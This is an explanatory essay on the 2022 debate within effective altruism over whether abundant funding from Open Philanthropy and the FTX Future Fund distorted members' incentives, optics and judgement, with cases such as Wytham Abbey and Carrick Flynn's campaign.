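# The 2022 debate over whether abundant effective altruist funding distorted incentives

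## How money became abundant in effective altruism by 2022

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find and carry out the ways of doing the most good with given money and time. It began around 2010 among students and young philosophers in Oxford, alongside like-minded groups in New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. Much of its early work concerned global poverty. *Effective altruism*, an August 2022 Axios article on the movement's change of scale, summarizes the original idea: if $4,000 can save a life in Uganda, perhaps by paying for mosquito nets, then a person is morally obliged to send the money there rather than spend it on travel, restaurants or art. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates how much good each dollar does at particular charities. Giving What We Can collects pledges from people to donate a share of their income. Some members went further and chose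 to "earn to give", taking highly paid jobs in order to donate much of their pay.

Over the following decade, many leading members came to accept longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists hold that future people matter as much as people alive now, and that there could be vast numbers of them. If so, an event that ended civilisation would be far worse than the immediate deaths alone, and even slightly reducing its probability would be very valuable. Longtermists came to worry most about catastrophes from advanced AI and engineered pandemics.

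AI safety is the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing such a catastrophe. It was harder to fund than biosecurity, where donors could pay professionals who were already doing the work. Benjamin Todd pointed out in *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), a review published by the movement's careers advice organisation, 80,000 Hours, that AI safety had no such community. Money therefore took longer to go out, because donors had to pay for people to enter the field as well as for the research itself. This led to AI safety community building, which is the use of paid recruitment, courses, retreats, fellowships and offices to bring people into work on AI risk. Few funders outside the movement took an interest. Within it, Todd estimated that about 60% of giving across all causes went through a single grantmaker, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025).

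### From a basement office to billionaire donors

In 2013 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's central organisations, rented its first office, a poorly lit room in the basement of an Oxford estate agent. William MacAskill, in *EA and the current funding situation* (2022), remembers about a dozen people working there, and an early donor who visited and first asked whether this was legal. Lunch was baguettes and plain hummus every day. Staff started on £15,000 a year before tax. CEA could pay that only because MacAskill, a philosopher and one of its founders, had lent it his entire savings of £7,000. One of its first major donations was $10,000 from Julia Wise, who was earning a prison social worker's salary.

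Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna were the first donors to change the scale of effective altruist funding. They are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, which granted around $30 million a year in 2014 and 2015 and $200 million to $300 million a year by 2017. It then kept its spending steady for several years while it reviewed its results and built up its staff.

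Sam Bankman-Fried's money arrived much faster. He had set out at 20 to earn to give, worked as a trader, and then founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Forbes put his wealth at about $9 billion in April 2021 and at $16.2 billion that July. By May 2022 MacAskill was citing an estimate of $24 billion, essentially all of which Bankman-Fried intended to give away. Gary Wang, another FTX founder, had an estimated $5.9 billion and planned to use most of it for EA causes.

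MacAskill put the wealth behind Open Philanthropy at $14 billion, a figure he said was two years old. Todd had put the same donors' wealth at $22.5 billion in July 2021, after a long rise in technology shares. There is no single correct total for "EA money" in this period because it moved by billions with the stock market. MacAskill estimated that, at a real return of 5%, the movement could spend about $2 billion a year from all this wealth without drawing down the capital.

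### The funding overhang and the funding bar

Todd set out in 2021 to compare the money with the people available to use it. He estimated that committed funds were about $46 billion, give or take $10 billion, but warned that his numbers were extremely rough and mostly off the top of his head. Moskovitz and Tuna accounted for $22.5 billion and the FTX founders for $16.5 billion, so two small groups of donors held about 85% of the total. The movement was giving away roughly $420 million a year, or about 1% of the total. When organisers asked leading members in 2020 what share it should be giving, the median answer was 3%.

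Todd estimated that effective altruism had 7,400 active members, of whom perhaps 2,600 were strongly committed. The money committed to the movement had grown by about 37% a year since 2015, while membership had recently been growing by 10% to 20% a year.

People in the movement called the result a funding overhang, meaning more money promised to a cause than its existing people and projects can use well. Todd illustrated it with what he called "semi-made-up numbers". He assumed that EA donors employ 30% of the members at an average cost of $100,000 each and can spend 2% of their capital every year without running it down.

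| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed funds | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Members | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Yearly cost of employing 30% of them | $75 million | $225 million |
| Yearly income at 2% | $200 million | $1,000 million |
| Overhang per year | $125 million | $775 million |

The number of people triples in this example, and the overhang still grows sixfold. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Donors who meant to use up their capital over 30 years could withdraw 3% or 4% a year, which would make the surplus much larger. But counting only members' salaries overstates the surplus, since donors can also pay outside academics or buy things. Todd placed the overhang in longtermist causes and in "meta" work, which builds the movement itself. He thought it was less obvious in global health.

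Todd did not consider the surplus wasted, because its owners could invest it and spend it later, but he thought the movement was losing good projects for lack of people to start, run or assess them. He judged one more well-suited research leader, manager or grantmaker to be worth more than an extra donor giving $3 million a year, and often more than one giving $10 million. A year later, Owen Cotton-Barratt's *What I mean by "funding overhang"* (2022) described the same situation in terms of two flows, people willing to do projects and money available to fund them. When the flows are roughly in balance, more of either gets more work done. In an overhang, there is more money than the available people can use well, so another good project leader adds more to this year's work than another million dollars does. Cotton-Barratt most wanted readers to remember that the extra million still has some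 value.

The funding bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a grantmaker will still fund a project. If a grantmaker ranks proposals by expected value per dollar and funds them from the top down until the budget runs out, the last proposal funded sets the bar. A bigger budget lowers the bar if the proposals stay the same.

GiveWell's funding bar is unusually visible because it is a multiple of the cost-effectiveness of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. In May 2022 MacAskill estimated that GiveWell would have more money than it could allocate even if it lowered its bar from eight times GiveDirectly's cost-effectiveness to five times. AI safety has no agreed unit like this, so outsiders can only guess at its funding bar.

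A grantmaker with more money may be right to fund a project it would have rejected the year before, and may examine it just as closely. Complaints about "lower standards" can mean either a lower bar for funding or careless assessment, and the two claims need different evidence.

### The FTX Future Fund

The most ambitious attempt to spend the new money came in February 2022, when the FTX Future Fund's team of four promised at least $100 million in grants and investments that year, and in principle up to $1 billion if they found enough outstanding projects (*Announcing the Future Fund*, 2022). The upper figure was more than twice what Todd thought the whole movement had been giving annually. Most of the fund's money came from Bankman-Fried, with major contributions from Wang, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh. MacAskill was one of the four, which is relevant to his views on funding, although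 he wrote his May 2022 post in a personal capacity.

The fund's areas of interest included the safe development of AI, biological risks, better institutions, economic growth and effective altruism itself. Its staff especially wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year well, and they said their main aim for 2022 was to test ways of giving money at scale. Its first open call closed on 21 March after receiving about 1,700 applications.

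The fund also tried regranting, in which it gave chosen individuals budgets for recommending grants. According to FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022), the first 21 regrantors typically had between $250,000 and a few million dollars to use within about six months, and staff screened their recommendations mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and fit with the fund's charitable purpose.

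### Promised money and money in hand

Nearly all the large figures above describe assets that people owned and said they would give. MacAskill used the term "potential funding" for the assets of people who planned to give them to EA causes.

Bankman-Fried's fortune shows how far estimated wealth could exceed the money available for grants. When investors buy shares in a private company, the price they pay implies a value for the whole company, and Forbes applies that value to the founder's stake. The funding round of July 2021 valued FTX at $18 billion and added $7.9 billion to the estimate of Bankman-Fried's wealth. Turning the stake into grants would have meant selling shares, and Todd expected that trying to sell a large part would crash the price, since FTX's founders held most of the company. He added that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value in a market crash or to a competitor. At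 the time, its founders were giving away only millions of dollars a year.

MacAskill said he had once been unsure whether Moskovitz and Tuna were a fluke. If they were, a change in their interests or a fall in Facebook's share price would have considerably reduced the movement's prospects. FTX's success made him more confident about the long run, but he warned that potential funding could drop sharply within five years, "especially if FTX crashes".

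The funding outlook changed within weeks. GiveWell (2022) reported in July that six months earlier it had held more money than it could spend on opportunities above its bar, but that it now expected to have too little to fund all the good opportunities it was finding. The Future Fund had granted around $100 million by the time FTX collapsed that November, according to the EA Forum's entry *Future Fund*. That was less than 0.5% of the fortune Bankman-Fried had seemed to have in the spring.

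So when members argued about a flood of money, the increase in grants was real but fairly modest, and people expected far more to come. That expectation itself mattered, because people choose careers, start organisations and write applications according to the money they think is coming.

### The debate of spring 2022

Most of the argument took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's public discussion site. Nathan Young's *I feel anxious that there is all this money around*, posted by the end of March 2022, reads more as a list of worries than an argument. Young thought most of these feelings were probably irrational but deserved attention because they affected what he did. He wrote that more money for the world's worst problems was good, and that he was grateful to Bankman-Fried for earning it and giving it away. He had seen "little evidence" that the Future Fund or the EA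 Infrastructure Fund, a smaller funder of movement-building, had lowered their standards for mainline grants.

Young saw regranted money differently. Several people had contacted him about it, and he suspected that a typical member could now get, say, $10,000 more easily than a year before. He acknowledged that the change might have had more to do with his own position than with the Future Fund, and that quicker help for well-meaning people might be a good thing. He disliked a running joke that anyone with an idle plan, such as learning to rollerblade, should apply to the Future Fund for it, because it suggested that anyone could get in. He worried that outsiders would come to see the movement as full of grifters. His unease was also partly personal, since he had lived on about $12,000 a year for several years after university and found it surreal that he could now consider applying for a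 salary five times as large.

His remark about mainline grants is an outsider's impression, and the replies to the post showed how hard it was to get better evidence. One commenter advised anxious readers to turn the worry into a hypothesis, for instance that funders were lowering the bar, and look for evidence. Another replied that answering the question requires inside knowledge, which a fund's staff may keep to themselves simply because they are busy and uncomfortable airing disagreements among colleagues in public.

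Sharper posts followed over the next two months. Early in April, a Forum user called CitizenTen warned in *The Vultures Are Circling* that people had heard money was easy to get and that some were feigning commitment to get it (quoted in jenn, 2025). On 12 April George Rosenfeld argued that free spending was harming the movement's image and could impair the judgement of the people it funded. MacAskill's post of 10 May called for "judicious ambition", meaning scaling up spending while guarding against its harms. Two days later Theo Hawking argued in *Bad omens in current community building* (2022) that student groups focused on engaging large numbers of newcomers were driving away many of the people the movement needed most. Ben Kuhn, also in May, thought the biggest risk was grift, meaning that people would seek the movement's money or status while only pretending to share its aims. On 24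 May Marisa, in *The EA movement's values are drifting. You're allowed to stay put* (2022), told members uneasy about the new spending and priorities that they might leave the movement because their own values had stayed the same.

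## Lavish spending and the people it puts off

Effective altruists used to bond over feeling awkward in expensive restaurants, because the money could have done much more for someone else. By the spring of 2022, some local groups were paying for weekly restaurant dinners to encourage discussion, and student organisers were hearing that all-expenses-paid retreats were among the most useful events they could run. Rosenfeld (2022), in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, reported that he now had to answer objections to this spending more often than traditional objections to effective altruism, such as whether anyone can compare charities.

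Several people had asked Rosenfeld whether his transatlantic flights to EA Global, the movement's main conference, were a good use of charitable money. Others doubted that anyone could seriously think sending privileged students to an Airbnb for the weekend was the most effective use of a donation. Rosenfeld added that these people had not yet heard about the Bahamas visitor programme, which brought effective altruists to the islands where FTX was based.

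He thought most of these programmes were probably worth the money and should continue. His complaint was that the spending looked wasteful and self-serving to many people, since effective altruists were spending charitable money on each other. He had heard this from committed group members and from a sympathetic student who might otherwise have been more involved, as well as from people who disliked the movement anyway. Separately, he worried that generous funding would distort the judgement of the people who received it.

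In a reply to his post, a Forum user called freedomandutility described a party where the organisers had overspent by hundreds of pounds on food that mostly went to waste, and thought that seeing this as a newcomer would have made them much less likely to stay. Another member, calebp, answered that the waste mattered much less than alienating newcomers. He would pay so much to attract one person suited to longtermist work that a few hundred pounds of food seemed negligible. A third reader agreed in substance but said the answer still made him fairly uncomfortable.

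### Frugality as a costly signal

A costly signal is behaviour that shows commitment because it is harder for someone who is faking to keep up. MacAskill gave the example of a person who lives on rice and beans and gives away part of their income. He takes that person's claim to be morally motivated seriously. Someone who flies business class may also be morally serious, and may have bought the ticket to arrive rested and get more done, but outsiders have a much harder time telling.

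A behaviour is evidence of commitment to the extent that it is more common among committed people than among everyone else. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of committed members live very frugally and only 5% of the others do. Seeing someone live that way then multiplies the odds that they are committed by eight. If the movement buys everyone dinner, committed and uncommitted people both eat it, so a newcomer can learn almost nothing about their commitment by watching them, even if the members are as committed as ever.

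Benjamin Todd, replying to Rosenfeld, agreed that frugality had worked as a hard-to-fake signal of altruism but no longer did. Another commenter, Zachary Brown, thought it reasonable for outsiders to look for acts that altruism explained better than selfishness did. He suggested that the movement give some prestige to people who had made great personal sacrifices, perhaps by inviting someone who had held an effective hunger strike to give a conference keynote.

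So the newcomers most likely to leave are those who came looking for sacrifice. A commenter called Bessemer12 had, when young, chosen doing good over a career in finance or consulting, and took all the free things on offer as a sign that the work wasn't intrinsically motivating. Sonia Albrecht, a student at the University of California, Davis, found that her left-wing peers would have dismissed her as not altruistic if she had not lived frugally. Marisa wrote a post on drifting values for people who had already left.

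Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had the opposite reaction when he first encountered effective altruism. Groups hesitated to spend money on retreats, dinners and pay even when the benefits seemed to far outweigh the costs. He took this as some evidence that members were behaving as they thought an altruistic person should, rather than working out what would do the most good. A community more willing to spend would have convinced him more. He had no strong view about which reaction was more common.

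Ryan Carey added that the movement's frugal past had already kept away people who disliked frugality, so members who judged by each other would underestimate how many such people there were outside it. Ben West reported that when he was hiring, many more candidates asked why the salary was not far above market rates, if the work was so important, than asked why an organisation that cared about impact would pay so much.

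These replies weaken any general claim that spending repels good people, but the worry about students remains, because someone negotiating a salary is in a different position from a first-year deciding whether to come back next week. Both effects could easily be real in different audiences, and nobody in the discussion had measured their relative size.

Todd also thought the old signal had been an expensive one. Frugal groups would refuse to pay for a bigger table at a student fair even when it would bring in more sign-ups. Members lost time to small savings, or burned out from guilt. People who wanted an ordinary middle-class life and a family went to work at large technology companies instead, and people with dependants or from poor families could not afford to join at all. He proposed four replacements:

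- an obsessive intellectual interest in doing good
- intense focus on the top priority
- taking on unconventional projects with large possible benefits and a good chance of failure
- giving away at least 10% of one's income

Todd said the difficulty was finding signals that are both hard to fake and easy to explain, and most of the signals on his list fail on one or the other. A commenter called Agrippa pointed out that a person can "nerd out" endlessly without ever helping anyone. Chana Messinger noted that risky projects involve sacrifice, since they mean giving up security and being willing to look foolish, but a generous grant removes some of the risk. Giving 10% of income meets both criteria best because it costs money and takes one sentence to explain, although it is a weaker signal when the salary came from effective altruist donors.

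MacAskill was less worried about the spending itself than about how people handled it. Most of the cases that had upset people seemed to him to be "unforced errors", in which members had got carried away, talked flippantly about money, or not thought about how something would look. He also thought some of the stories had become distorted in the retelling. He recommended avoiding luxurious surroundings and jokes about spending, especially on campuses. Rosenfeld similarly wanted groups to book cheaper hotels and earlier flights, publish rough estimates of what their events achieved, and stop advertising that people with money wanted to pay students to do things.

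If MacAskill was right, the movement could have avoided most of the offence while keeping most of the spending. But he also recommended that prominent people show restraint publicly, citing Sam Bankman-Fried, whose veganism and Toyota Corolla he called "awesome". Bankman-Fried is now serving a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. A billionaire gives up little by driving a modest car, and if he wants people's trust, he may gain much more than he loses.

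### The comparison with malaria nets

Effective altruism had taught its audience to compare every expense with the lives the money could save. Rosenfeld said that every $5,000 or so spent on speculative longtermist projects statistically meant one life lost in the short term. Newcomers were hearing this alongside the claim that the movement had more money than it could spend effectively, while people were still dying of malaria. Rosenfeld feared that excellent people who arrived through global health or animal welfare would find the contrast absurd and leave, including some who would later have become longtermists. He did not argue that more money should necessarily go to global health.

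Julia Wise replied that money for GiveWell's recommended charities was also growing fast, and that in the previous year it had exceeded what charities above the funding bar could use. This was a good answer until GiveWell's forecast changed that July. Jack Lewars had already objected that GiveWell would need more donors to reach its target of $1 billion a year. His instinct was that a team retreat would probably do considerably less good than the same money spent on bednets.

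The commenter Linch instead pointed out that Open Philanthropy had spent about $200 million on criminal justice reform, more than all its spending on effective altruist community building up to then, so if those grants were a mistake, they had wasted far more than any party. The comparison is sound as a guide to where the money went, but it does little for optics, because students notice the uneaten food without ever seeing the grant database.

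Members disagreed about whether AI safety was more or less exposed to this criticism. Chris Leong thought longtermists were less exposed, since people accept high pay for AI researchers and are less likely to compare it with the needs of starving people. Marisa replied that the public accepts those salaries because AI researchers could earn as much elsewhere, but that large payments to community builders, whose projects might have a tiny chance of saving the world, would look much worse.

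### What retreat participants reported

Nearly all the evidence so far is anecdotal. The commenter AllAmericanBreakfast complained that Rosenfeld had inferred the discomfort of "many" members from two blog posts and some mixed comments, and asked for a proper survey. Trevor Levin then supplied some numbers from Harvard's effective altruism group, which had worried about the same thing before its spring retreat and asked about it in an anonymous feedback form.

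All 18 people who filled in the form rated how uncomfortable the retreat's spending had made them feel, on a scale of 1 to 10. The mean was 3.1, the median was 3 and the most common answer was 1. Nobody mentioned money when asked for an overall opinion, and nobody proposed spending less next time. Several people suggested additions that would have cost more. When asked whether the retreat had made them feel more or less like part of the community, respondents gave a mean answer of 8.3 and a median of 9.

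One person rated their discomfort at 9, but also praised the planning, wanted daily Covid tests added and gave a 9 for wanting to be part of the community. Ben Millwood wondered whether they had read the discomfort scale backwards, and Levin thought this possible and perhaps more likely than not. Changing that 9 to a 2 would lower the mean to about 2.7.

Levin acknowledged the main weakness, that everyone in the sample had chosen to attend an all-expenses-paid retreat. Rosenfeld was worried about people who would hear of such a retreat and stay away, and the sample could not include them. The data are evidence against the stronger claim that the spending made the participants themselves uneasy enough to stop taking part. Another organiser, Ben Schifman, had heard from people who disliked their group spending money on food, drink and nice rooms, but could not tell whether any of them had stopped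 coming. He suggested comparing attendance at similar events with and without catering, which would have given better evidence.

### Carrick Flynn's campaign

Rosenfeld argued that even if most funders were careful, a single misstep could attract headlines and stick in people's minds. He compared this to the unilateralist's curse, in which any member of a group can act alone, so the least cautious member decides for everyone.

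Five weeks later, Carrick Flynn lost the Democratic primary in Oregon's new 6th congressional district. Many effective altruists had supported him as a champion for pandemic prevention. ASB (2022), in *The best $5,800 I’ve ever donated (to pandemic prevention)*, described him as the first person to run for Congress on that platform. ASB led biosecurity grantmaking at Open Philanthropy but wrote in a personal capacity. The $5,800 in the title was the legal limit on one person's donations to a candidate.

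A super PAC is a political group that can spend any amount on a candidate as long as it does not coordinate with the campaign. Bankman-Fried's super PAC, Protect Our Future, spent $11.4 million supporting Flynn, a record for a single super PAC in a House primary, according to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn* (2022). Another $846,000 for Flynn, who is white, came from Justice Unites Us, a group that aims to support Asian Americans in politics. Federal reporting rules allowed the group to wait until after the vote to reveal that its money had come from Protect Our Future.

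Suspicion began well before election day. OPB's *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon's new congressional district* (2022) reported in April that no other congressional candidate in the country had attracted even half as much outside spending that year as Flynn. In a public radio report carried by GPB, Flynn recalled people talking as if someone were secretly "buying a congressman", and laughed about a tweet that showed him as the Manchurian Candidate. The House Majority PAC, which works to elect Democrats to the House, also backed him and had to defend taking sides in a primary; its spokesman told HuffPost that the main reason was electability. According to Willamette Week's *Crypto Billionaire's Super PAC Goes Negative in Final Days* (2022), Protect Our Future reported in the last days of the race that it had spent $813,000 on an advertisement against the front-runner, Andrea Salinas,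 the group's first attack on any candidate.

Salinas won easily, leading Flynn 41% to 19% in early returns on election night, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022). A week later, the newspaper counted all spending by each campaign and its super PACs and found that Flynn's side had spent $14 million, or $1,217 per vote, against $100.80 per vote for Salinas (Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon*, 2022). A rival's campaign manager thought so much money had turned the election into a referendum on Flynn.

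Flynn had other problems besides the money. He had made little contact with local Democratic leaders and had alienated environmentalists by attacking protections for the northern spotted owl. These weaknesses make it hard to say how many votes he lost because of the backlash, but his loss shows that the advertising could not make up for them.

The race did attract bad headlines, but they were about cryptocurrency, and many readers could have missed the link to effective altruism. Some people close to the race did notice it. The Forum post *To those who contributed to Carrick Flynn in Oregon CD-6* asked Flynn's donors to support Salinas in the general election. It argued that their money and that of super PACs "guided by EA principles" had made her more likely to lose. She won that November. In *Some potential lessons from Carrick’s Congressional bid*, Eth (2022) thought the lessons effective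 altruists had learned from the race might prove worth more than it had cost.

### Wytham Abbey

Wytham Abbey is a manor house near Oxford, built in 1480. Effective Ventures, the charity formerly called the Centre for Effective Altruism, bought it in April 2022 for about £15 million as a venue for workshops and conferences. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling £17.3 million (about $23.2 million at the time) to buy, renovate and run the house, and none of the money came from FTX.

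Claire Zabel, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, explained the reasoning in the Forum discussion *Why did CEA buy Wytham Abbey*. Her team had surveyed about 200 people involved or interested in longtermist work, and many said that in-person events had strongly influenced them. Rented venues were costly and sometimes had problems after an event had begun. When Open Philanthropy committed the money in November 2021, it was looking for more ways to spend and experimenting with a "default to yes" for projects that were ready to start and fitted its priorities. Because Effective Ventures could resell the house, Zabel's team estimated the real cost in the low millions.

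The New Yorker mentioned the purchase in a long profile of MacAskill in August 2022, but few members reacted. Many first learned of the house in December, weeks after FTX collapsed, when Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the movement, tweeted about it. The Forum post *Reflections on Wytham Abbey* pointed out that the owners could have avoided a lot of trouble by announcing and explaining the purchase early. Members also discovered that Zabel was on the board of Effective Ventures when she assessed its grant application on behalf of Open Philanthropy. She said both organisations knew this and that the board role was unpaid, but Jack Lewars was astounded that nobody else had handled the application.

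Some of the outrage had little to do with cost. One participant in the discussion thought a modern conference centre at £30 million, twice the price, would have drawn fewer bad headlines than an old mansion. Another, who worked at an American university, calculated that his own department's building would cost about $44 million to replace. Others thought defenders were ignoring the rent the house could earn. At the local rental yield of at least 4%, a £15 million property could bring in £600,000 a year, and using it for workshops meant losing that income even if the house kept its value.

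Zabel said she regretted that Open Philanthropy's staff had discussed how the purchase would reflect on their own organisation but had neglected its effect on everyone else. She still thought that rejecting a good project because of how it looked should require a strong reason. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, came to a similar view in March 2024. The grant no longer met the funding bar, which had risen since FTX's collapse, but he did not mind this, because a funder with no such grants would have been spending too cautiously before. He did regret not objecting at the time. He had failed to foresee that an "effective altruist castle" would become a symbol of hypocrisy and harm people who had nothing to do with it.

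By then Open Philanthropy had asked Effective Ventures to sell the house. Max Daniel, who led the evaluation, explained in the thread *Is there going to be a post-mortem including an explanation* that the house cost more to run than Open Philanthropy would now pay for its benefits, although it would have comfortably met the funding bar in force before November 2022. Many members had assumed the reason was embarrassment, but Daniel ranked publicity among his ten most important considerations and outside the top three, below such ordinary matters as the number of bedrooms and bathrooms. He said it mattered mainly because some organisations that might have held events at the house did not want the association, though some of them were more concerned about being linked with effective altruism at all. His account is the most direct evidence that the bad press put anyone off.

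Effective Ventures completed the sale in November 2025 for just under £6 million. It lost about £9 million, before running costs, in exchange for roughly two years of use as a venue. Country estates had become harder to sell, and the charity chose not to wait for a better price. Even so, Zabel's estimate of a cost in the low millions had been far too optimistic, and so had the defenders who told critics the house was simply an investment, as a commenter in *Guy Raveh's quick takes* remarked. Some critics who disliked how the purchase looked had also been right about its cost.

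The trade publication Civil Society reported the sale in February 2026 under the headline *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m*, though the article explained that the money for the house had not come from crypto.

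## Whether generous funding bends people's judgement

Rosenfeld also worried about the people whom free dinners did not put off. He thought that when joining meant giving up money and defending unpopular ideas, most members had considered the arguments carefully and accepted them. He feared that the new perks would affect what sincere members believed.

Motivated reasoning means reaching the conclusion that suits one's interests while believing one has weighed the evidence fairly. It differs from lying, because an applicant who fakes an interest in AI safety to get a grant knows what they really think. Rosenfeld was sceptical when friends in finance told him they worked at Goldman Sachs to improve the world, and he thought effective altruists had reason to be just as sceptical of themselves.

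### The student with a free book

Rosenfeld asked readers to imagine a first-year student who reads a free copy of *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's introduction to effective altruism, and wants to get involved. The student learns that effective altruist organisations will pay them to build a longtermist group at their university, fly them to conferences and provide almost anything else they need, which no other student society can match. Rosenfeld asked how much time the student would then spend examining longtermism's core claims, and how likely they would be to walk away if they weren't quite sure.

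The book may have convinced the student for good reasons, but once they hear about the job, they also have a financial reason to stay convinced. If they find a serious flaw in longtermism, they lose the pay and the trips, so they have less reason to look for objections. They can judge every argument they read honestly and still end up with a lopsided view. If they changed their mind after a term spent persuading other students, they would also have to tell their friends they had been wrong.

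Rosenfeld had thin evidence that this was happening. He had spoken to several organisers who were not convinced of longtermism but worked on it because it was funded. They don't quite fit his theory, since they knew they were unconvinced and the money had not yet changed their minds.

Funding can also shift a group's overall opinions by changing who belongs to it, even if no one changes their mind. *EA culture is special; we should proceed with intentionality* (2022) makes this point about what it calls "epistemic erosion", arguing that generous funding attracts more people who care about money and status. Suppose 100 students try out a group and 40 of them come to accept longtermism. If only those 40 stay, a newcomer can infer something from the group's size about how persuasive the arguments are. If free travel keeps another 20, a third of the members are unconvinced, and a newcomer who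 judges support for longtermism by the number of members will overestimate it.

One reader, michaelchen, pointed out that the pay and travel were available to new effective altruist groups in general, so the student could have taken them without becoming a longtermist. But he agreed that longtermists could expect more later, including grants from the Future Fund. He also thought that spending so much on student food and conferences made no sense by the standards of global poverty work. This, he noted, gave organisers who were already spending the money a reason to favour longtermism, which could justify it.

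### Experiments on money and moral judgement

Rosenfeld cited research showing that financial incentives can significantly alter moral judgements. In *Equity or equality?* (2014), DeScioli, Massenkoff and colleagues ran three experiments in which two people did a job together and one of them divided the payment, either equally or in proportion to the work each had done. The participants preferred whichever rule paid them more, and they also judged that rule to be fairer and more moral.

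The last experiment showed a limit to this effect. Earlier, the players who divided the money, called Typists, could justify a larger share by the work they did. This time both partners transcribed one paragraph, which removed that justification. According to Newswise's *People change their moral values to benefit themselves over others*, 78% of Typists split the money equally, and their moral judgements no longer shifted in their own favour. Self-interest seems to have influenced people's sense of fairness only when they had a respectable argument for taking more.

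Three experiments with one simple game are a narrow basis for a claim about a social movement, but other research supports it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, 2010) studied private judgements as well as public statements, and found that people's judgements are easily influenced by affiliation with someone who has an interest in the result. If the effect had appeared only in public statements, it could have been mere politeness towards whoever was paying.

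Doctors face a similar problem when they earn more by operating. Money is unlikely to affect the decision when a patient plainly does or doesn't need surgery. Behavioral Scientist's *An Extraordinary Story for the U.S. Supreme Court* points to the cases in between, where the incentive can determine a doctor's decision without the doctor noticing.

Longtermism has many cases in between. Rosenfeld thought it was the most exposed part of the movement because it had the most money, the most complicated philosophy and the weakest feedback. A charity that hands out mosquito nets can check whether people use them and whether fewer children die. Someone who funds a student group in the hope of preventing an AI catastrophe decades later may never find out whether it helped. There are serious arguments on both sides, as in the experiments where the bias appeared, and mistakes can last for years because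 evidence of them is slow to appear. Rosenfeld thought longtermist careers were probably among the most valuable available, but he worried that members would find it very hard to notice if this was wrong.

We can't tell from the experiments how many students became longtermists because of the money. Nor are the experiments a reason to trust the other side more. People who work in global health also have salaries to protect, and a critic known for attacking longtermism would find it awkward to change their mind.

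The most recognisable examples of motivated reasoning in the replies to Rosenfeld were about ordinary spending. Trevor Levin, the Harvard organiser, had seen groups correctly decide that saving $10 on food wasn't worth half an hour of a meeting, then conclude that saving thousands of dollars wasn't worth a few hours of one organiser's time. Saving $3,000 in three hours works out at $1,000 an hour, far more than almost any student earns. Peter Wallich described an effective altruist who offered to spend about $140 of the movement's money on Uber rides so that the two of them could meet. They used Zoom instead, which worked perfectly well for what turned out to be 30 minutes of set questions. Another commenter, Imma, pointed out that looking for savings is unpleasant, so people will be tempted to apply the rule "spend money to save time" too often.

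### Letting funders decide what matters

A Forum user called freedomandutility was choosing between three internships and a summer of online courses and start-up work. One internship paid £11,000 more than the other options. They wanted to choose on impact alone but found it hard to ignore the money. Larks replied that they shouldn't ignore it, because high pay was evidence that the donors thought the organisation important and that the organisation thought the applicant important.

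It is reasonable to treat pay as a signal of which causes matter, and doing so involves no self-deception, since people who know little about a field often do well to follow those who know more. But another commenter, weeatquince, pointed out that the signal's value depends on how far one trusts a few big grantmakers. If thousands of members judge causes by the salaries on offer, their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond the opinion of the people who set the budgets. Rosenfeld had similarly thought it plausible that experienced grantmakers would steer the incentives well, but wanted members to notice that they were moving their confidence from the movement as a whole to a handful of people.

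Eight days before Rosenfeld's post, MathiasKB (2022) estimated in *Issues with centralised grantmaking* that about a dozen grantmakers were together responsible for hundreds of millions of dollars. They couldn't know everything, so they relied on shortcuts: whether someone they knew could vouch for the applicant, whether the applicant had an impressive background, and whether the plan fit their own view of how to improve the world. MathiasKB thought these were sensible questions for any one grantmaker to ask, but that because all the grantmakers asked them, lived in the same places and knew the same people, they would overlook the same good projects.

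MathiasKB compared funders to antivirus programs. Two programs that each catch the same 90% of viruses are no better than one, but if their errors are independent, the second catches 90% of what the first misses, and together they catch 99%. Similarly, funders with different backgrounds could find good applicants whom existing funders had missed.

One reply raised the unilateralist's curse, where the same arithmetic counts against having more funders. Suppose each of two independent funders would mistakenly approve 10% of harmful projects. An applicant needs only one approval, so 19% of harmful projects would get funded. With ten such funders, the figure would be 65%. Adding independent funders gets more good projects funded but also more harmful ones, and which effect matters more depends on how much damage a bad project can do. MathiasKB accepted this and suggested trying new methods in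 areas where mistakes would be less dangerous. Another commenter wanted to recruit grantmakers from different countries and academic fields, which could reduce shared blind spots without adding more people who could each approve a harmful project.

Other commenters defended the small group. One argued that grantmakers already consulted many outside experts, and that the hardest decisions required them to share sensitive information with colleagues they knew well. A similar disagreement had come up under Rosenfeld's post, where andrew_richardson worried about grantmakers socialising with the people they funded. Emrik answered that a funder learns a lot about someone's abilities from years of friendship. The funder also comes to like the person, which is why freedomandutility wanted applications without names.

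Applicants can adapt to funders' tastes without changing their own beliefs. *Some half baked worries about 'EA has loads of money now'* describes this as a principal-agent problem, in which one person pays another to do a job and can't easily check the result. For example, if Alice pays Bob to clean her house but has poor eyesight, Bob can get away with leaving it dirty. Busy grantmakers similarly struggle to check projects that look good at a glance. Applicants learn to propose what will get funded instead of what they think is most valuable. A grant also feels like confirmation from clever, well-informed people that the plan is good, so an applicant who began by guessing what a funder wanted may come to believe in the plan.

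MacAskill was more worried about a culture of deference. Paying everyone less would not fix this, because people can defer to a respected grantmaker who gives them no money. A later post, *Decision making and decentralisation in EA*, adds that many members thought the movement was more centralised than it was. Its groups had separate owners, information moved fairly freely, and decision-making power was somewhere between centralised and decentralised. Members who assumed that the central organisations were in charge of everything could see a problem and leave it to those organisations.

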